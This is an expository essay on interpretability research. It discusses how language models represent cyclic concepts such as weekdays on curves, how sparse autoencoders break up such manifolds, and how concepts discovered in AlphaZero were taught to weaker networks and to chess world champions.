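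The averaging matters because an effect in one context might depend on that particular sentence. An activation that makes the word "bridge" more likely across many texts is a better candidate for the concept of a bridge. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as lying within a band of intermediate layers.

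The paper's name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, most of what the brain does is automatic, while a small part of its contents becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar role in language models. Their claim is about what the representations do, and a model could have such a workspace without having any experiences.

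The lens avoids two of the autoencoder's problems. Its units come with words attached, so nobody has to guess a label from examples, and it finds them partly by their effect on the model's output. But it can only find concepts that the model can output as words. A concept that no language has a word for would be hard to detect, as would the automatic processing outside the workspace. The effects of small changes also only approximately predict the effects of large ones. When Templeton and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate the effects of turning features off, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual effects.

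## Days, months and positions: concepts that lie on curves

A dictionary gives each feature its own direction, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as a particular bridge. The days of the week are different because they repeat in a fixed order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched dictionaries for groups of features that together represent such a concept.

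"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped the features of a GPT-2 dictionary by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted their principal components. In one group, the seven days lay in calendar order around a circle. Another group held the months of the year, and a third held the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, an open model, also had circles for days and months.

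The researchers ranked 1,000 such groups automatically by checking whether each cloud of points could split into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split because they can vary separately, but a circle would not, because knowing one of its coordinates leaves at most two possible values for the other. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

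The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can therefore have the circle and still be unable to do this arithmetic.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word "Monday", moved the point to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

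### A straight line between two days

Put Monday at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, with the other days following at steps of 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43). Ordinary steering moves the state along a straight line:

p(t) = (1 − t) · Monday + t · Thursday

The alternative is to turn the point around the circle.

| Share of the way | Point on the straight path | Distance from the centre | Nearest day on the straight path | Place on the circle |
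|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | Monday (0 away) | Monday |
| 1/3 | (0.37, 0.14) | 0.39 | Monday (0.65 away) | Tuesday |
| 1/2 | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.22 | Tuesday and Wednesday (0.81 away) | between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| 2/3 | (−0.27, 0.29) | 0.39 | Thursday (0.65 away) | Wednesday |
| 1 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1 | Thursday (0 away) | Thursday |

Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, and the middle of the straight path is almost that far from every day, so it doesn't represent any particular day.

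What a model does there is a separate question. If the model uses only the angle, the straight path still takes it through Tuesday and Wednesday, but quickly. They are the nearest days for 29 per cent of the straight path and two-thirds of the curved one. Both paths end at Thursday, so either works if the only goal is to turn Monday into Thursday.

### How Claude keeps track of a line of text

Positions in a line of text have an order but don't repeat. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to add up the tokens' lengths to work out whether the next word will fit.

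Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's state in layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance between them. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over one stretch of it, such as 35 to 55 characters. The stretches are wider at higher character counts. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

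When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where a new line should start. In a prompt that had reached 42 characters, they also swapped in the average state for other character counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line before the word "aluminum".

A simple linear probe predicts the character count very well (R² = 0.985), so a straight line might seem enough. But 150 positions on a line would either crowd together or need activations of very different lengths. A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. As a simplification, suppose the current count i and the line width k lie on a circle of radius 1 at angles iθ and kθ. If the model turns the first point by an angle δ, the dot product of the two is

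cos(kθ − iθ − δ)

This product is largest when k − i = δ/θ, that is, when a certain number of characters remain. On a straight line, the product would be proportional to i × k, which does not peak at a particular value of k − i.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that do something very similar. The cosine similarity between the vectors for counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before the turn, but almost 1 afterwards for widths slightly larger than the count. Several heads use different offsets, so together they estimate how much room is left. Later the model represents the remaining room and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. This is stronger evidence than moving a point and watching the output, because it shows how the curve's shape helps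 the model.

### Steering along the curve

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* uses a simpler case to explain why the path matters. Its researchers trained a small network to predict the next image of a car in a valley from the current image and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing). The network turns each image into 64 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and these points trace a curve as the car changes position.

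When the researchers moved the network's state along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved the state in a straight line between the same two points, the image became garbled and then the car jumped to its final position. Some straight paths also crossed another part of the curve, and there the car appeared at the position represented by that part.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe the test in detail in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and repeat it on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, this curve is also a loop, because when the model answers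 "Friday" it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

| Concept | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

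The matches are correlations between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve. The departures measure how far the steered model's outputs stray from that curve over the whole path. On straight paths, probability often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any of the answers.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, starting from a path through normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the activation curve fairly well for weekdays (R² = 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path) but less well for ages (0.47, compared with 0.24).

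The comparison is biased towards the curve, though. The straight path uses only the averages for the start and end, while the curve passes through the average of every answer in between. Steering a model to its own average state for "Tuesday" should produce "Tuesday" whatever shape the curve has. A fairer comparison would join neighbouring averages with short straight lines. If that worked equally well, the order of the days would still matter, but the path wouldn't need to be a smooth curve.

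In the car experiment, the researchers calculated the probability of each position from the distances between activations. The probabilities therefore agree with the activation curve partly by construction, so the images are better evidence.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports more curves in layer 19 of the same Llama model, including curves for age and temperature. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running in a circle and lightness as another dimension. Moving the model's activations between the averages for different values smoothly changed how it described a temperature or named a colour from its web code.

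### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the circle behaves more like seven separate states.

Gupta and colleagues moved the model's state around the circle in equal steps, in layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they steered in layer 28, as it had for Wurgaft and colleagues. They argue that the state in late layers translates almost directly into output probabilities, so a smooth result there doesn't show that the model represents anything between the days.

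Next they looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. They gave the model sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the hour shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then had the model complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

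The gaps between the days also stayed mostly empty when the day was uncertain. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even.

In ordinary web text, the points for each day were so widely scattered that they at first seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven clear clusters, because the text before the day had mostly moved all seven points together.

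The days are still in order around the circle, but these results suggest that researchers drew the curve between them and that the model doesn't use it. The sensitivity test is the least certain part, because nobody fully understands why models respond less to small changes around some states. The names of days also account for much, but not all, of the effect on the output. Weekdays have only seven values, so they were always more likely to form clusters than temperature or colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

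A 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that a model can arrange a repeating concept in a circle without using that circle to calculate. The 2024 intervention therefore shows that later layers get the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add days by turning it.

### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

If some concepts are curves, a dictionary of single directions will have trouble representing them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* starts from a model in which each active concept contributes one point on its own curve or surface:

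x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as "Tuesday" on the weekday circle, and fᵢ maps that position into the activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula expresses the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers treat the formula as a useful assumption and don't claim that it holds for real networks.

A dictionary could represent the weekday circle with two features that span the circle's plane and vary in strength from day to day. The researchers call this capture. It could instead tile the circle with features that each cover part of it. They call the tiling shattering if the parts hardly overlap, as with one feature per day, and dilution if many features overlap and partly repeat one another.

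They prove that an idealised decoder captures a manifold in k dimensions if k entries span those dimensions, the reconstruction error is small, and

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

where μ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, between any two entries in the dictionary. For a circle in a plane, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so all entries must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For six dimensions, as in Claude's representation of line position, the limit is 1/11, or about 85 degrees. Dictionaries that split San Francisco into several similar features are unlikely to meet this condition. Real autoencoders also can't use negative amounts of a feature, so two perpendicular features reach only a quarter of their plane.

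The researchers trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a curve took far more features than the curve had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Goodfire describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A researcher looking at the dictionary features that rebuild this curve would see labels such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, and the names of parties in legal opinions, which don't reveal that the curve is about rhyme.

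A researcher therefore has to find out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, but features for opposite sides of a circle can point in very different directions. The 2026 study looks instead at which features fire together or exclude one another, using the Ising model from physics. Each feature has a state s, which is 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole pattern is

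P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The hᵢ account for how often each feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between features i and j. If there are only two features and both h are zero, J = 1 makes them e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be in the same state as in different states, and J = −1 reverses that ratio. Capture should produce positive links and shattering should produce negative ones, so the method groups features by strong links of either sign.

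This method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers still call the method a workaround, because features with several roles make the links less clear. Their comparison with cosine similarity covered only three manifolds, with three features for each.

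### Why text produces circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to a symmetry in how often words occur together. For two months, this frequency, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the time between them. January and February, for example, occur together about as often, relative to chance, as June and July.

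An example with the four seasons shows why this gives a circle. As in Nava and Wyart's explanation of hierarchies, we start with a matrix of how strongly words occur together. Here we suppose the entry is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones.

| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Strength |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 + 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 4.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
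| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 − 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 |

The strongest pattern is the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average. If we use the next two patterns as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

With more items, the patterns become waves. If x is an item's place in the cycle, from −1 to 1, the nth pair of coordinates is proportional to aₙcos(πnx) and aₙsin(πnx). When the association between words fades exponentially with the interval between them, the size of these waves for a large number of items is

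aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)]

where σ sets how slowly it fades. The first pair draws the circle and the later pairs add ripples to it. With σ = 1, which is half a cycle, the second pair has 27 per cent as much variance as the first. A sequence that doesn't repeat, such as the years of history, gives an open curve with ripples.

These predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a language model. Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence that mentions two months, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the time of year, which also help determine the months' positions.

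*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in a small autoencoder that compresses lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The months form a circle, and "Christmas" points in a direction similar to "December", so the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other. Overlap between directions can therefore be useful, although it is only noise in the usual account of superposition. When the researchers gave the network more room, the directions for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, so the circle depends on the need to compress as well as on the calendar.

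Counts of which words appear together can't explain every circle. Circles also form in networks that learn addition that wraps around, as on a clock, from number pairs they see only once, even though no numbers tend to appear together in the data. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the task, which the network solves with sines and cosines. Accuracy was 94 per cent when they kept only the directions that represent the sines and cosines, and fell to 3 per cent when they removed them.

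### Convex regions in an image model

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes instead that concepts in DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels, are convex regions that add together. The model's representation of a piece of an image might combine "rabbit" from a region for animals, "brown" from one for colours and "fluffy" from one for textures.

The idea starts from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average Σ wᵢvᵢ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its output therefore stays inside the convex region whose corners are some of the vectors vᵢ. The model then adds the outputs of its heads. If one head's region is A and another's is B, the possible sums form a region called the Minkowski sum, which is also convex. For any a and a′ in A and b and b′ in B,

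t(a + b) + (1 − t)(a′ + b′) = [ta + (1 − t)a′] + [tb + (1 − t)b′]

and the first bracket is in A and the second in B.

The paper connects this with Gärdenfors's claim that natural properties in human thought are convex regions. But the convexity of each head's output follows from the design, so an untrained network would have it too. The corners are a better test, because nothing in the design would put a recognisable rabbit or brown at one of them without training.

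A circle isn't convex, since the straight line between Monday and Thursday leaves it, but the disc inside it is. Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty about the day moves the model's state inwards, so points inside the disc may represent a day the model is less sure of. In that case, the weekday circle would be the edge of a convex region.

### Are curves an alternative to directions?

Those who think concepts are straight directions can reply that a circle is made of two such directions. Engels and colleagues partly agree. They call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, and non-linear only in the sense that one dimension isn't enough. Prieto and colleagues go further for the circles in clock-like addition, where the sine and cosine can each be read along a straight direction and together account for the whole shape.

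The reply is correct about reading the state but less convincing about changing it. A researcher who increases only the sine pushes the state off the circle, so the two directions don't behave like two separate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They consider the curve simpler when researchers already know which quantity to look for, and the features more useful for discovering that quantity.

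The word "manifold" implies more than either description needs. A footnote in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls it "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leaves open whether real representations meet the mathematical definition. A good fit can't settle this, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. Stronger evidence would be ordinary inputs whose states fall between the known points and lead to intermediate outputs. Weekdays have so far failed that test. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying it on colour, which has real shades between the ones we name.

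## AlphaZero's chess concepts

Colours and weekdays have names, so researchers knew what to look for inside a model. An agent could also have concepts that people have no word for. Chess is a good place to look for them because computers have long played better than people, and centuries of recorded games show how people play.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The program then runs a search that uses the network to explore many possible continuations before it chooses a move.

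### Human concepts in a self-taught player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players already know. They trained linear probes on each layer, at many points during the network's training, to predict concepts such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. They took some of the concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose scoring rules reflect human knowledge.

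Probes predicted many of the concepts poorly until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. From then on, their accuracy rose quickly through the network's first ten or so layers and levelled off in later ones. Probes on the raw position or on the untrained network also predicted these concepts poorly, so the trained network must have made the information easier to read.

The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. King safety and mobility began to matter later than piece values. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between different versions of AlphaZero and described much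 the same order.

These are correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, and they cover only part of the network. Stockfish's score for material became harder to predict from the later layers as training went on. An automatic method for splitting up the activations found patterns in those layers that the researchers mostly couldn't explain. The later layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for any concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

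### A direction that separates good plans from bad ones

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts using AlphaZero's choices between lines of play. When its search ranks one line above another, the higher-ranked line may contain more of something that raises AlphaZero's evaluation. They needed a different method from the one used to find the emotion vectors in Claude, which averaged over stories about a named emotion, because that is impossible for a concept without a name.

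Let z⁺(t) be the network's activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻(t, j) the activations at the same step of a worse line that branches off at step j. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ = Σ |vᵢ|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j

The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates pushes most of them to zero, as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder does for features. As written, however, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. A working version has to require a positive gap between the lines' scores.

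Here is a made-up example with three coordinates and a required gap of 1:

| Step | Chosen minus rejected | Gap along (0, 1, 0) | Gap along (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 5 |

Both vectors meet the constraints, but the first has a total size of 1 and the second a total size of 3, so the method picks the first. The first coordinate favours the chosen line at steps 1 and 3 but not at step 2, so it can't fully explain the plan.

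The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late by taking positions on which two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

Finding a vector that satisfies the constraints from a single plan proves little by itself. One of the layers used has 16,384 coordinates, far more than the number of constraints, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them. Many such vectors fit only the position they came from.

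### Teaching a weaker network

Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples. They searched for new positions in which the chosen line also scored higher than a rejected one along v, and called these the concept's prototypes. (Unlike Rosch's prototypes, they need not be typical.)

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then checked how often the two agreed on the rest. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

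A student that studies some positions and then plays better in others must have learned something that carries over between them. What it learned must also be useful, because the test measures the student's moves. A picture of clusters can't establish either point, because k-means would find clusters even in random data.

However, the prototypes may be good teaching material in general, not just for one concept. As a control, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less on the concept's positions than those trained on prototypes, as expected, but they also improved less on other random positions. Training a student on one concept and testing it on another would help show whether the prototypes teach a specific concept or help more generally.

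The student also started with much of the teacher's knowledge, since it was an earlier version of the same network. The student's progress doesn't show that AlphaZero uses v to choose moves. Steering AlphaZero along v would test that.

### Is the concept new?

Every grandmaster might already know a teachable concept, so Schut and colleagues also tested for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then compared the directions that the two sets of activations span.

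The researchers first counted the independent directions in each set of vectors, a number called the rank. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the first two. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones.

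AlphaZero's games might simply contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the raw positions have almost the same rank in both sets (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games). This is only partly convincing, because rank doesn't capture unusual combinations of pieces very well.

The second step scores each concept. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the main directions in the human games, and a₁, a₂ and so on those in AlphaZero's games. With k directions from each,

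novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where the computer chooses the weights βᵢ and γᵢ to rebuild v as closely as possible. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept better.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the human directions are, in order, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and AlphaZero's are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). With one direction each, the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the novelty is 0.28. With two, AlphaZero's directions rebuild v exactly, but the human directions still leave an error of 0.64 because they miss the third coordinate, so the novelty is 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the concepts, leaving less than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

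The comparison may favour AlphaZero, because the concept vectors came from its own games. One could check this by extracting vectors from human games in the same way and seeing how many count as new. The score also measures what people play rather than what they know, and a grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

### Four world champions

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

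| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

For example, in the first puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster who studied it developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, White would be lost after that trade. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two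 of four after it.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but admit that it isn't obvious what the positions have in common. In Räz's terms, they know part of the concept's extension (the positions it applies to) but little of its meaning. The players may have learned to recognise something that nobody can yet put into words, or the puzzles may share only AlphaZero's general style.

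The players probably did improve, but their scores are inconclusive and give weaker evidence than the published standard error suggests. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, players would improve on 8 or more of the 10 concepts where scores changed about 5 per cent of the time. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Players solve whole numbers of puzzles, so any set of gains and losses that fits the reported counts has a standard error of at least about 0.3.

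It's also unclear what caused the gain. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start to look for stranger moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think it's less likely with players this good, who search for non-obvious ideas anyway. An easy control would be to include puzzles in the last phase for concepts the player hadn't studied. A general taste for strange moves would help with those too, while knowledge of a particular concept wouldn't. Each player also studied different concepts, so a larger gain could come from a better learner or an easier concept. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one would be needed to draw statistical conclusions.

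### A network built to pass concepts on

The students and the grandmasters received AlphaZero's concepts through examples. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can receive a concept directly, as a list of 20 numbers.

The network, called CATS Net, takes an image and a concept vector and outputs whether the image shows that concept. One part turns the vector into multipliers called gates, and the other part applies them to the features of the image. For example, gates of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) turn the features (1, 2, 3) into (0.9, 0.2, 1.5), which nearly removes the second feature. Given a different vector, the network checks the same image for a different concept. CATS Net necessarily uses its concept space, because it can't do the task without it.

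Training alternates between adjusting the network with the vectors fixed and adjusting the vectors with the network fixed. On new images from 1,000 categories, accuracy ranged from 86 to 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The image features come from ResNet50, a network that had already learned to classify the same 1,000 categories, so the concepts didn't form from raw experience.

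Guo and colleagues compared the concept space with the 49 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had derived from people's odd-one-out choices. Over 332 concepts, the two dissimilarity matrices correlated at 0.29 when the researchers averaged 30 separately trained networks. The correlation for single networks averaged only 0.06 to 0.07, so most of each network's arrangement of concepts is specific to that network.

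They also matched each human dimension with the most similar of a network's 20 dimensions. For tools, food, furniture and long, thin things, the match passed the usual significance threshold in nearly all 30 networks, but that threshold is meant for a single comparison. With 20 independent comparisons, a human dimension unrelated to any of the network's would pass at least once about 64 per cent of the time, or in about 19 of the 30 networks.

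The concept space also matched brain activity only weakly. Twenty-six people named pictures of 95 objects in a scanner. After the researchers accounted for the ResNet50 features, the concept space had a correlation of 0.04 with activity in the visual areas that process objects. The dimensions derived from human choices reached 0.056, and the researchers estimate that a perfect model would reach only about 0.25.

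For the transfer test, Guo and colleagues trained 100 pairs of networks on a smaller set of images. In each pair, the teacher learned 100 categories and the student learned 99. A translation network learned to convert the teacher's vectors into the student's, using only the 99 categories they shared. The researchers then translated the teacher's vector for the missing category, such as "apple", and gave it to the student. With its weights unchanged, the student judged images of that category correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

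The student must have received some usable information about apples, something that two similar-looking maps could not have shown. But the vector may convey little more than that an apple resembles a pear or an orange. In a related test, a network trained with word embeddings as its concept vectors recognised a new category from the embedding of its name 75 per cent of the time. A better baseline would be the vector of the most similar category the student already knows. If the student finds apples nearly as well with the "pear" vector, it has learned little from its teacher.

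Researchers could try the same kind of transfer between separately trained copies of AlphaZero, which don't all play alike. McGrath and colleagues found that, in one well-known opening, two training runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, while two others strongly favoured a different one. If a translated concept vector from one run helped another find the right plans, the concept would be less likely to be a quirk of a single network.
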